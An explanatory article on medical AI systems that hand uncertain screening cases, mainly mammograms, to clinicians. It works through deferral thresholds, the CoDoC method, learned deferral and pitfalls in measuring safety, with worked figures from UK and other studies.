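# AI systems that defer to clinicians in screening and diagnosis

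## How screening is read and where a model can hand cases over

Some medical AI systems decide high-confidence cases themselves and pass the rest to a clinician, a step called deferral. The deferral rule determines which cases go to the clinician, usually by applying one or two cut-offs to a score that the model gives each case. Developers have built such systems for breast and chest X-rays, eye and skin photographs, cervical smears and tissue samples. They hope to reduce clinicians' routine reading without missing more disease. Whether a system achieves this depends a good deal on who would otherwise have read the case, how often that person errs, and what happens to a patient once someone suspects disease.

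In most European breast screening programmes, two people read each examination, so a model can take over some of the reading while a person still looks at every examination.

### Ten thousand women

The UK programme invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram every three years. A mammogram is a breast X-ray, usually with two views of each breast. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Two readers judge each examination in the UK, which is called double reading, while the United States normally uses one. British readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 examinations a year.

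*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.12 million women at 43 English centres. At the reading rates in that paper, if 10,000 women attend screening, the first reader flags about 530 as needing more tests and the second flags about 500. Both readers flag some 345 of the same women, the first alone flags 185, and the second alone flags 155. The readers therefore disagree about 340 women, and neither flags the remaining 9,315.

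The two reads are not fully independent, because at many centres the second reader can see what the first decided. When the first reader wanted more tests after a woman's first screen, the second agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they couldn't.

The next step is arbitration, a further review by a third reader or a small group. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, here 340 cases, and send the 345 women whom both readers flagged straight to further tests. Others review every proposed recall, here 685 cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found both practices among the five UK services they compared in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of examinations to review, and the two that reviewed every proposed recall sent 5.6% and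 12.1%. A unit in Gateshead began reviewing agreed recalls after the national target for recall rates fell in 2021, as Morrell, Lowes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Change of arbitration strategy in an NHS BSP unit*. In Germany, a consensus conference follows whenever either reader is suspicious, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The amount of work created by an extra flag from a model therefore depends on the local rule.

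After arbitration, the programme recalls about 410 of the 10,000 for further tests. If all 345 agreed flags lead to recall, only 65 of the 340 disputed ones do. The true split is a little different, because some of the centres that Cooper and colleagues studied also arbitrated agreed recalls. Recall is more common at a first screen, when readers have no earlier images to compare. In Northern Ireland, 5.1% of women were recalled after a first screen and 2.1% after a later one, according to HSC Northern Ireland's *Breast Screening Programme Annual Report 2023-2024* (2026). The UK standards require rates below 9% and 4% respectively.

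A recalled woman attends an assessment clinic, where staff may examine her, take more mammograms, scan the breast with ultrasound or take a small tissue sample (a biopsy). Cooper and colleagues counted 86 cancers per 10,000 women; the latest English rate, used from here on, is 90. That leaves 320 recalled women who went through the worry and the tests without having cancer. The official leaflet, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, gives similar figures per 100 women: 96 need no more tests and 4 do, of whom 1 has cancer.

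The other 9,590 women receive a normal result. About 30 of them will develop an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. By the proportions in *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, official guidance last updated in 2020, reviewers who re-examined these 30 women's mammograms would find that 24 were normal, 4 showed a cancer that most readers would have missed, and 2 showed one that most readers would have caught. Many interval cancers would therefore still occur even with an excellent reader, human or machine.

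### Scores, thresholds and the basic measures

A mammography model gives each examination a score that rises with the suspicion of cancer. Somebody must then pick a threshold, also called an operating point, at which the output changes from one decision to another. Manufacturers may supply several. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that tested a product with four thresholds, ranging from the one that raised the fewest false alarms to the one that caught the most cancers.

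By this count, 120 of the 10,000 women have cancer (90 found at screening and 30 found between screenings) and 9,880 do not.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are flagged. Double reading finds 90 of 120, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who are cleared: 9,560 of 9,880, or 96.8%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that are truly free of disease: 9,560 of 9,590, or 99.7%.

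The table sets these beside two thresholds for an invented model, and beside a "rule" that clears everyone without looking.

| | Women flagged | Cancers among them (of 120) | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 410 | 90 | 75% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Invented model, high threshold | 600 | 90 | 75% | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Invented model, low threshold | 3,000 | 108 | 90% | 70.7% | 99.8% |
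| Clear everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 98.8% |

As the last row shows, cancer is so rare in screening that clearing everyone without any assessment still gives an NPV of nearly 99%. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from an advertised NPV of 99% for a screening product without also knowing its sensitivity and how common the disease is.

Sensitivity figures need careful reading too, because they depend on which cancers a study counts. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, report a sensitivity of only 48% for ordinary double reading at two London centres. This doesn't mean the readers were unusually poor, because the study also counted cancers found at the next screen, three years later, and readers could hardly have found most of those the first time.

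A deferral rule can use both thresholds at once. The invented model would clear the 7,000 women below the low threshold, flag the 600 above the high one and defer the 2,400 in between to a reader. The first question is what the programme does with a case once the model has cleared or flagged it. How to choose the thresholds is a separate, harder question.

### Positions a model can take

The literature has no settled names for these arrangements, and "triage" causes the most confusion. Kelly and colleagues use it for a model that sends each examination to one reader or two, whereas in GEMINI it means that the model replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. It is safer to ignore the label and ask which cases a person still sees and what new mistake the arrangement makes possible.

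When the model acts as a **second reader**, one person reads every examination and the model gives the other opinion. In the version Warren and colleagues tested, the model's opinion counts as a full vote, and disagreements go to arbitration. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes a more cautious design in which the model's read counts only if it matches the first reader's. Otherwise, the system defers the case to a second person, as in ordinary double reading. A narrower variant accepts the model's read only when both the model and the first reader would clear the woman. All three designs add the risk that the first reader and the model both miss a cancer that a second person would have caught. Giving the model a full vote can also send many more healthy women to arbitration, where the arbiters may dismiss some of the model's correct flags along with the false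 ones.

Two people reading 10,000 examinations make 20,000 reads before arbitration. A model with a full vote would cut the human reads to 10,000 if it could read every examination. However, Warren and colleagues had to leave out 8.7% of women because the product did not accept their examinations, for example when a woman had implants. Those examinations still need two people, so the total would be about 10,900 human reads, plus any added by arbitration.

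**Sorter into single or double reading.** The model scores each examination first, and the score determines whether one or two people read it. The Swedish MASAI trial worked this way. If a model marked 1,000 of the 10,000 women's mammograms for double reading, people would make 11,000 reads. At least one person still reads every mammogram, but a cancer with a low score now depends on a single reader, who may know that the score was low.

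In **autonomous rule-out**, the model clears an examination as normal and no clinician looks at it. At the low threshold in the table, 7,000 examinations would go unread, including those of 12 women with cancer. No one would have a chance to find these cancers until symptoms appeared or the women were next screened. Two readers would also have missed some of them, so the harm from rule-out is limited to the cancers the readers would have caught. A programme can count those only by having people read the same examinations.

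**Safety net or extra reader.** Readers work as usual, and an alert appears when they clear a case that the model scores as highly suspicious. In GEMINI, the model's opinion stayed hidden until routine reading had finished. Arbiters then reviewed the examinations that only the model had flagged, which made up 12.4% of the total. Because people still see every case at least as often as before, the typical error is an unnecessary recall. Used alone, this arrangement only adds work, so De Vries and colleagues combined it with a second-reader arrangement that saved reads elsewhere.

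**Sorter of referrals.** Outside screening, a model can decide which of a family doctor's patients need to see a specialist, for instance by assessing photographs of suspicious moles. The specialist sees only the patients the model passes on. These patients have already sought help, and disease is more common among them than among people being screened. Suppose 500 of 10,000 referred patients have cancer, and the model has the same 90% sensitivity and 70.7% specificity as in the third row of the table. It would wrongly clear 50 people, compared with 12 in the screening example, and about one in 135 cleared patients would have cancer, compared with one in 583.

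Two other uses are easy to confuse with deferral. One is decision support, in which a clinician sees every case along with the model's advice, perhaps a score or a box around a suspicious area, and makes the decision. The 2026 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* treats it as a separate family for that reason. Because clinicians still read every case, decision support saves time only if it makes them read faster. It typically fails when a clinician follows bad advice. Readers already rely on each other in this way. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) found that second readers in a Scottish service agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

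Prioritising changes only the order of reading. Suspicious examinations move to the front of the queue, the same people still read every examination, and the harm from a wrong score is delay. The same software may serve several of these purposes. De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows in GEMINI with a single product, so a buyer can learn very little from a product's name about which cases people will still read.

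### Why health systems want deferral

The main reason is a shortage of readers. The UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes, and it forecasts that 22% of breast radiologists will retire. In the latest year the consultant workforce grew by 4.3%, while complex imaging in England grew by 9%. These figures cover radiology as a whole and are only a rough guide to screening, where radiographers do some of the reading. Still, double reading for England's 2.15 million screened women requires about 4.3 million reads a year before any arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study from Norway, also describes double reading as a growing strain amid a global shortage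 of radiologists.

AI has so far done little to reduce the workload of UK radiology departments. Three-quarters of them now use it, and over half use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. One likely reason is that a radiologist still has to read the scan when the tool only gives advice.

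## Choosing which cases the model decides

A deferral rule can safely reduce clinicians' reading only if the model decides cases on which it is at least as reliable as the clinician it replaces. Designers usually select these cases by the model's confidence, but cases that are easy for the model are often easy for clinicians too, so handing them over saves time without improving diagnosis. For the combination to be more accurate than either alone, the model and the clinician must err on different cases, which researchers call complementarity. The rule must also predict, before anyone reads the image, which of the two is more likely to err.

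### Two cut-offs on one score

The simplest rule uses two cut-offs, so that the model decides cases with very low or very high scores and defers the rest. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this rule on mammograms from the German screening programme. They used a separate validation set to place the lower cut-off so that 97% of cancers scored above it and the upper cut-off so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. If those percentages held for the 10,000 women in the running example, 90 of whom have a cancer that double reading finds, the model would clear about three of the 90 and flag about 200 healthy women.

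The researchers next applied the rule to two screening sites whose images had not been used to build the model. These sites supplied 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, which the researchers weighted to match the mix in ordinary screening. A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. When the model decided every case alone, it was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. When the two cut-offs were used to divide cases between them, the same model and radiologists together exceeded the single radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point. The model correctly cleared 63.0% of all examinations.

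Moving a single threshold normally raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse, but using two cut-offs allowed both to rise. Below the lower cut-off, the model clears some healthy women whom radiologists had flagged, which removes those false alarms but misses a few cancers. Above the upper cut-off, it flags some cancers that a radiologist had cleared, but adds some false alarms. In this test, the model caught more additional cancers than it missed and removed more false alarms than it added.

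Leibig and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen normal examination 95.1% of the time overall, and 98.2% of the time among the cases the model decided. Some of that rise comes from removing the middling scores, which would usually raise the figure for any model. The model also did better than the radiologists on those same cases, which is better evidence that it performs well on them.

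The choice of cut-offs decides how a programme spends the benefit. These are four of the settings from the external test:

| Cancers above the lower cut-off (validation set) | Normal exams below the upper cut-off (validation set) | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | −0.4 points | +2.5 points | 73.8% |
| 97% | 98% | +2.6 points | +1.0 point | 63.0% |
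| 99% | 98% | +3.8 points | −0.1 points | 44.5% |
| 99% | 95% | +6.1 points | −2.4 points | 44.5% |

A programme that is very short of readers might pick the first row, where the small loss of sensitivity could have been due to chance. A programme whose main concern is missed cancers might pick the last row and accept more consensus conferences.

These gains are measured against a single reader, before the second reading and the consensus conference. Every cancer in the data had been found by double reading, which therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by this count. The extra 2.6 points are cancers that one reader missed and the other caught, so they add nothing to the programme's total. Because the data contain no interval cancers, the model could not get credit for detecting a cancer that both readers had missed. Nobody read a mammogram with the system running, and the simulation assumed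 that radiologists would accept every confident decision. In the planned product, however, a radiologist would see a prefilled normal report for a low-scoring examination and an alert after clearing a high-scoring one. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

An extreme score can also be unreliable. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch rule designed with this in mind. Sarah Verboom, a doctoral candidate at Radboud University Medical Center, explains there that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Her group's model therefore estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. The uncertainty is based on the most suspicious region of the image and is highest when the probability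 for that region is close to one half. When the uncertainty is low, the model clears or recalls the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

Verboom's group tuned this rule on half of 41,469 old Dutch examinations and tested it on the other half. The model's results were certain for 38% of examinations, which reduced the radiologists' reading by the same share. Recall stayed at about 24 per 1,000, and cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7 for double reading. The model would have missed only one cancer that screening had found, an early, non-invasive one that the first radiologist had also cleared. It would have decided alone for 19% of the women recalled, and Verboom suggests radiologists might review those cases to make the arrangement more acceptable. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the reduction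 in reading would come mostly from other women.

### Comparing clinician and model at each score

Both groups chose their cut-offs by trying settings on past cases and keeping one that performed well. This works well when the past cases include thousands of cancers. Most hospitals have far fewer, and a setting that looked best on a handful of cancers may have done so by luck.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, offer a more principled method called CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, which matters because hospitals can rarely modify an approved commercial product. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's decision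 and whether the person had the disease, but not the images.

Call the score z and the model's threshold θ. When it decides alone, the model flags every case with z at or above θ and clears the rest. The sensitivity of the combined system is then a sum over all scores: the share of diseased people who have a given score, multiplied by the probability that whoever decides at that score will flag them. Specificity is the matching sum for healthy people, with clearing in place of flagging. The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and tries to make this total as large as possible:

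λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Each score makes its own separate contribution to the total, so the designer can settle the scores one at a time. Moving the cases at score z from the model to the clinician changes the total by

A(z) = λ · p(z | disease) · [P(clinician flags | disease, z) − m] + (1 − λ) · p(z | healthy) · [P(clinician clears | healthy, z) − (1 − m)]

Here m is 1 if z is at least θ, because the model flags everyone with such a score, and 0 if z is below θ. The term p(z | disease) is the share of diseased people who have score z, and p(z | healthy) is the same for healthy people. The expression in square brackets is the clinician's success rate minus the model's. CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. If the estimates are right, no other rule that uses only the score can do better for the same θ and λ.

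Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Let λ be 0.8 and divide the scores into bands.

| Band | Share of all cancers | Share of all healthy women | Clinician right on cancers | Clinician right on healthy women | A | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above θ | 2% | 10% | 70% | 90% | +0.013 | Clinician |
| Far above θ | 30% | 0.2% | 90% | 50% | −0.024 | Model (flags) |
| Far below θ | 0.5% | 50% | 40% | 97% | −0.001 | Model (clears) |

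Just above θ, the model flags everyone, so it is right about every cancer in the band and wrong about every healthy woman. A clinician would miss 30% of those cancers, a loss of 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0048, but would clear 90% of the healthy women, a gain of 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.018. The net gain is about 0.013, so the rule defers to the clinician. Far above θ, deferring would lose 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.024 and gain only 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0002, so the model decides.

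In the running example, 120 women have cancer and 9,880 do not. Deferring to the clinician in the band just above θ misses fewer than one extra cancer and spares 889 healthy women a flag. In the band far above θ, it misses between three and four extra cancers and spares ten healthy women. The bottom row supports letting a model clear normal examinations. That band holds 4,940 healthy women, and a clinician who is right about 97% of them still raises 148 false alarms, while finding an average of 0.25 cancers.

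The weight λ needs careful thought because it determines how many false flags count as equal to one missed cancer. In the running example, a λ of 0.8 treats one missed cancer as equal to about 330 false flags. In a referral clinic where 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same λ treats one missed case as equal to only 76. A clinic like this that copied λ from a screening programme would therefore unknowingly give a missed case less weight, relative to a false flag, than the programme does. The formula also leaves out the clinician's time, so the model defers even for a tiny gain in accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues note that a designer can add a penalty for each deferral, so that the model decides more of the cases.

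### Why a few cancers need smoothing

To compute A(z), the designer needs to know how scores are distributed among diseased and healthy people and how often the clinician is right at each score. Healthy cases are plentiful, but one of the American hospitals in the CoDoC work had only 26 cancers for tuning. A band of scores containing 2% of cancers would hold about half a cancer on average, too few to estimate the clinician's success rate there.

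CoDoC deals with this through kernel density estimation. It represents each past case as a small hump spread over neighbouring scores, rather than a spike at its exact score, and adds the humps into a smooth curve. The estimate for a band with no cancers can then use evidence from the bands beside it. Without smoothing, many pairs of cut-offs tie for the best result on the past cases, and the data do not show which pair will work on new patients. The smoothed curve crosses zero at definite points, which become the cut-offs. The width of the humps is chosen by trial on a further set of cases.

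Dvijotham and colleagues compared the smoothed version with the simple search that Leibig's group had used. The two gave nearly identical results on the large British and tuberculosis datasets, but the smoothed version did better on new cases when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to tune on. The simple search is therefore probably adequate for a national screening programme, while the smoothed version is probably the better choice for a single hospital.

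### What CoDoC achieved on past records

The British test used the records of 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. The long follow-up lowers every sensitivity figure, as it did in the London study by Warren and colleagues.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
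| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the strongest result, because it is better than double reading on both measures and cuts human reads from 2.1 per examination to 0.7. Recalls would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false positives at 25% in their abstract, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), DeepMind's announcement of the journal paper, repeats the figure. The specificities in the table imply a fall closer to 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

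The other rows depend heavily on what counts as "no worse". The researchers tested for non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Their margin was five percentage points, which is very large for screening. In the running example, a five-point drop in specificity would flag 494 more healthy women, when the whole programme now recalls 410.

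This matters most for the preprint's boldest claim, that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. The version with that workload was tuned for specificity. It found 64.4% of the 414 cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 cancers. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher. Few screening directors would call that an improvement in accuracy, though some might accept the lower detection rate to free up so much reading time.

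CoDoC was also tested with readers whose decisions had not been used to tune it, and it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every one. Among women over 70, the model alone raised many more false alarms than the readers. The deferral rule had no access to age, but it sent more of these women's cases to readers because their scores fell more often in the uncertain range. This made up much of the difference in specificity, but the readers alone still had higher specificity in that age group.

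In the United States, the team first tried a different developer's model at NYU Langone Health, where one radiologist reads each examination. Combining the model with the radiologists kept their sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer human reads. The specificity gain looks solid because it is based on thousands of healthy women, but the sensitivity figures look unreliable because the test set held only about 30 cancers. On its own, the model had a sensitivity of 86.7%, which means it detected cancer in three fewer women than the radiologists did.

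In a more demanding test, researchers applied the model from the British study at an American community screening centre whose patients were new to it. Women there are screened every year, and the radiologists also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The model alone did worse than the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 48.3% against 50.0% and a specificity of 86.3% against 88.0%. The researchers left the model unchanged and retuned only the deferral rule, using 8,783 local examinations that included 139 cancers. Depending on the setting, the combination then beat the radiologists by 6.9 points on sensitivity or by 3.2 points on specificity, and it roughly halved their reading workload. The sensitivity gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 13.2 points. These results suggest that a model that performs worse than the local clinicians can still be useful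 to them, provided that somebody retunes the deferral rule on local records.

### When no score-based rule can help

The third application was tuberculosis, where the results were mixed. The records came from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Each had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, a molecular test that detects the bacteria in sputum. In practice, a clinic would use the X-ray to decide who needs the more expensive sputum test. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the X-rays independently, and all five products were more accurate than the radiologists.

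Sending some cases to a radiologist still helped with three of the products. Specificity rose by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points over the product alone, and a radiologist had to read the cases of roughly one in every three or four people. It did not help with the two best products, because CoDoC raised their specificity by nearly three points but lowered their sensitivity by a point or more. A clinic could get much the same trade-off without a radiologist by raising the product's threshold.

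Dvijotham and colleagues used a test that any hospital could copy to check whether CoDoC had failed or there was nothing to gain. They trained the rule directly on the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands instead of one. No rule based on the score could do better without also training on the test cases. For the two best products, even this rule barely improved on the product alone, because there was no range of scores at which the radiologists had enough of an advantage.

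The test is worth running before a hospital buys or builds anything, because it needs only past scores, decisions and outcomes. A poor result is good evidence that score-based deferral will not improve accuracy there, but a good result is much weaker evidence that it will. The rule is chosen using the same outcomes it is tested on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Even after a poor result, a hospital may have other reasons to defer, such as a legal requirement that a doctor see certain cases.

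Even when a model and a clinician make different errors, deferring cases by the model's score improves on both only if the score helps identify which of them to trust. Suppose that each gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and that they never err on the same case. Someone who always knew whom to trust would get all 100 right. Now suppose that a rule defers the 40 cases with middling scores to the clinician, whose errors are spread evenly across the 100 cases. If all of the model's errors are among those 40, the combination makes only the clinician's 4 errors. If the model's errors are also spread evenly, the model makes 6 errors on the 60 cases it keeps and the clinician makes 4 on the rest, so the total is still 10.

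Much therefore depends on whether the model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Dvijotham and colleagues also list whether the two parties decide independently and how skilled each is when working alone. Independence can be lost if clinicians see the model's output first, because they may then repeat its mistakes. A large gap in skill causes the problem seen with the two tuberculosis products, where the stronger party was better nearly everywhere. Sometimes there is a medical reason why each party is better at different cases, and a hospital can look for it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists in that study were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at early disease. Its decision rule reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

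### Rules that learn from more than the score

If the clinician's advantage can't be seen in the score, an obvious remedy is to base the rule on more information, such as the image itself or the type of disease. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Developers usually either train a second network on past cases to predict who should decide, or train the diagnostic model from the start with "defer" as an additional answer. A good deal of theory supports this approach, but the medical evidence for it is weaker.

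*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without help from a model. The model alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. Ordinary learned deferral also reached 92.0%, no better than the model alone. When the rule could also defer a case and show the radiologist the model's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

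The rule seems to have made this large jump mainly by learning which kinds of finding suit the model, the radiologist, or the two together, and probably not by recognising difficult images. A version that was given only the type of finding in question, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%, and the same network did worse when the raw image was added. A hospital might write such an assignment by hand. No single radiologist had read enough of the images, so the researchers had to pool the opinions of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the rule would suit any particular doctor.

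Learned rules can also defer the wrong cases. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned rules with five simpler methods that defer whenever a model's uncertainty is above a threshold. They used more than 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A good rule should defer the images that the model would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as more are deferred. With the learned rules, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after about 15% of images had been deferred in one case and about 40% in the other. One of these rules had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model could read them correctly. With three of the five uncertainty methods, accuracy rose as more images were deferred.

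The gap grew when the researchers blurred the test images or added noise to mimic a change in image quality. With added noise, one learned rule consistently deferred images that the model would have classified correctly. Some of the simpler methods gave nearly all images such similar uncertainty values that a tiny change in the threshold could send every image to a clinician. On photographs from a camera that was new to the models, none of them diagnosed glaucoma well enough for a comparison of deferral rules to be meaningful. No human reader took part in this study, so it shows which rules can find a model's errors but not whether a clinician would have corrected them.

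On this evidence, a hospital has little reason to start with a rule that learns from images. A rule based on the model's score has two or three numbers that staff can inspect and change, and it works even with products whose internals are inaccessible. CoDoC is a sensible compromise because it learns from clinicians' past decisions but uses only the score to choose which cases to defer. It still assumes that clinicians will read cases as they did in the past, which may not hold once they know that the model has deferred every case they see.

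All the CoDoC results come from historical records, as Dvijotham and Cemgil say, and so do the findings of Sun's and Wundram's groups. Verboom said in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that her team was planning a prospective study of the Dutch rule. The two-cut-off design has already been used live in the German study PRAIM, though radiologists remained responsible for every examination. Part of the delay may be organizational. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review that discusses CoDoC, attributes the limited use of such systems in healthcare to workflows that hospitals built for people alone and find hard to change.

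## Choosing what to measure

After choosing a deferral rule, a hospital still needs to check whether the rule is safe and worth having. A system can score very well on most of the obvious measures and still miss cancers, and two careful teams can report very different figures for the same model.

### What a high NPV hides

Suppose a model reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. It clears 6,000 women, including 2 with cancer, so its NPV is 5,998 out of 6,000, or 99.97%. Clearing 6,000 women at random would include about 48 with cancer and still give an NPV of 99.2%, less than one percentage point lower. The share of all cancers that the model clears is a more useful figure. It is 2 of 80, or 2.5%, compared with 60% for clearing women at random.

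Real records have the same problem. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, collected the errors reported in seven earlier studies. In a Danish study of 114,421 examinations, about 71,500 scored below the model's lower cut-off, and 105 of those were cancers found at screening or within two years. The NPV was 99.85%, close to the invented 99.97%, but the 105 made up 9.4% of all the cancers in the data. Readers probably missed many of them too. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the simulated system found 6.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.91 for double reading.

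Some studies divide missed cancers by all examinations, which makes the figure even smaller. In a Norwegian study that Zeng and colleagues include, the model missed a cancer in 0.17% of examinations, but those misses were 22% of the cancers.

A seller may also report that a model cleared no cancers. If the test set contained 80 cancers, the model's long-run rate of clearing cancers could still plausibly be as high as 3.7%. A model with that rate has a 5% chance of clearing none of the 80, because 0.963 to the power of 80 is about 0.05. With two misses, as in the example above, the rate could be as high as 7.7%. To show with the same confidence that a model clears fewer than 1% of cancers, a test would need about 300 cancers and no misses, which at this cancer rate means more than 37,000 women.

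### How long to wait for cancers to appear

Sensitivity avoids the NPV problem, but it depends heavily on follow-up. Kelly and colleagues tested a Google model on the records of 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 0.913 when they counted only cancers found by screening, and 0.541 when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

The gap comes from the mix of cancers. The records held 876 cancers found at that screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screen. The model flagged about 91% of the first group and 25% of each of the others, or 54% overall.

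Like Leibig's test data, the short count gives the model no credit for cancers that both readers missed. The longer count gives that credit, but it also includes many tumours that were invisible or absent at the time. A reader's sensitivity must therefore come from the same count as the model's. The first reader's sensitivity was 0.437 on the 39-month count.

Counting only the cancers found at screening can overstate a model's sensitivity. A Spanish study in Zeng's review included 98 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers. The model missed 13 of the interval cancers and none of the others. Its measured sensitivity was 88%, but would have been 100% without follow-up. The same count can also overstate the improvement from a software update. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected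 cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

Longer follow-up can also make a model look better than it is. Kelly's team counted an interval cancer as detected if the model flagged the woman, even if it marked the wrong place. The model marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged and the exact lesion in 58.1%. A clinic that investigated the wrong spot might well send the woman home, so the team recommends reporting results for each breast and, ideally, each lesion.

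### Women nobody investigated

In old records, the readers' decisions determined who had further tests, such as a biopsy. If a model flags a woman the readers cleared, there is no biopsy result to show directly whether the model was right. Researchers normally count her as healthy unless a cancer appears later. This causes verification bias, because a cancer that the model found and the readers missed can be counted as a false alarm.

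*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), from the body that advises the four UK governments on screening, describes most retrospective studies as biased for this reason. In GEMINI, senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations that only the model had flagged and found 11 cancers. In a study of old records without follow-up, all 1,345 would have counted as the model's mistakes. Even in GEMINI, the women whose flags the readers dismissed had no biopsy, and de Vries and colleagues do not yet have three years of follow-up for interval cancers.

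Follow-up reduces the bias if the records are complete, but they often aren't. Kelly and colleagues found gaps in local records of interval cancers and added known cases until each service matched its official rate. They also replaced most women who had no later screen. This made it more certain that the women counted as healthy were healthy, but it may have removed women who find it hard to attend regularly, whom screening programmes have particular reason to worry about.

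### When finding more cancer is not a benefit

A programme can watch several outcomes, and the quickest to arrive are the hardest to interpret.

| Measure | What it measures | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Women sent for further tests | Weeks | Falls if a system misses cancers as well as if it removes false alarms |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | Months | Rises with overdiagnosis |
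| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that surface after a normal result | Two or three years | So few cases that chance differences are large |
| Tumour stage and type | How advanced or aggressive the cancers are | Months at first, years for a full comparison | An earlier stage does not always mean a longer life |
| Deaths from the cancer | Whether screening saves lives | Often ten years or more | The model will probably be obsolete by then |

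Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. Treating it only causes harm, but the case looks like a success in the statistics. In the running example, double reading finds 90 cancers per 10,000 women, and 30 more surface as interval cancers. If a new system finds ten extra, some of those could be overdiagnosed.

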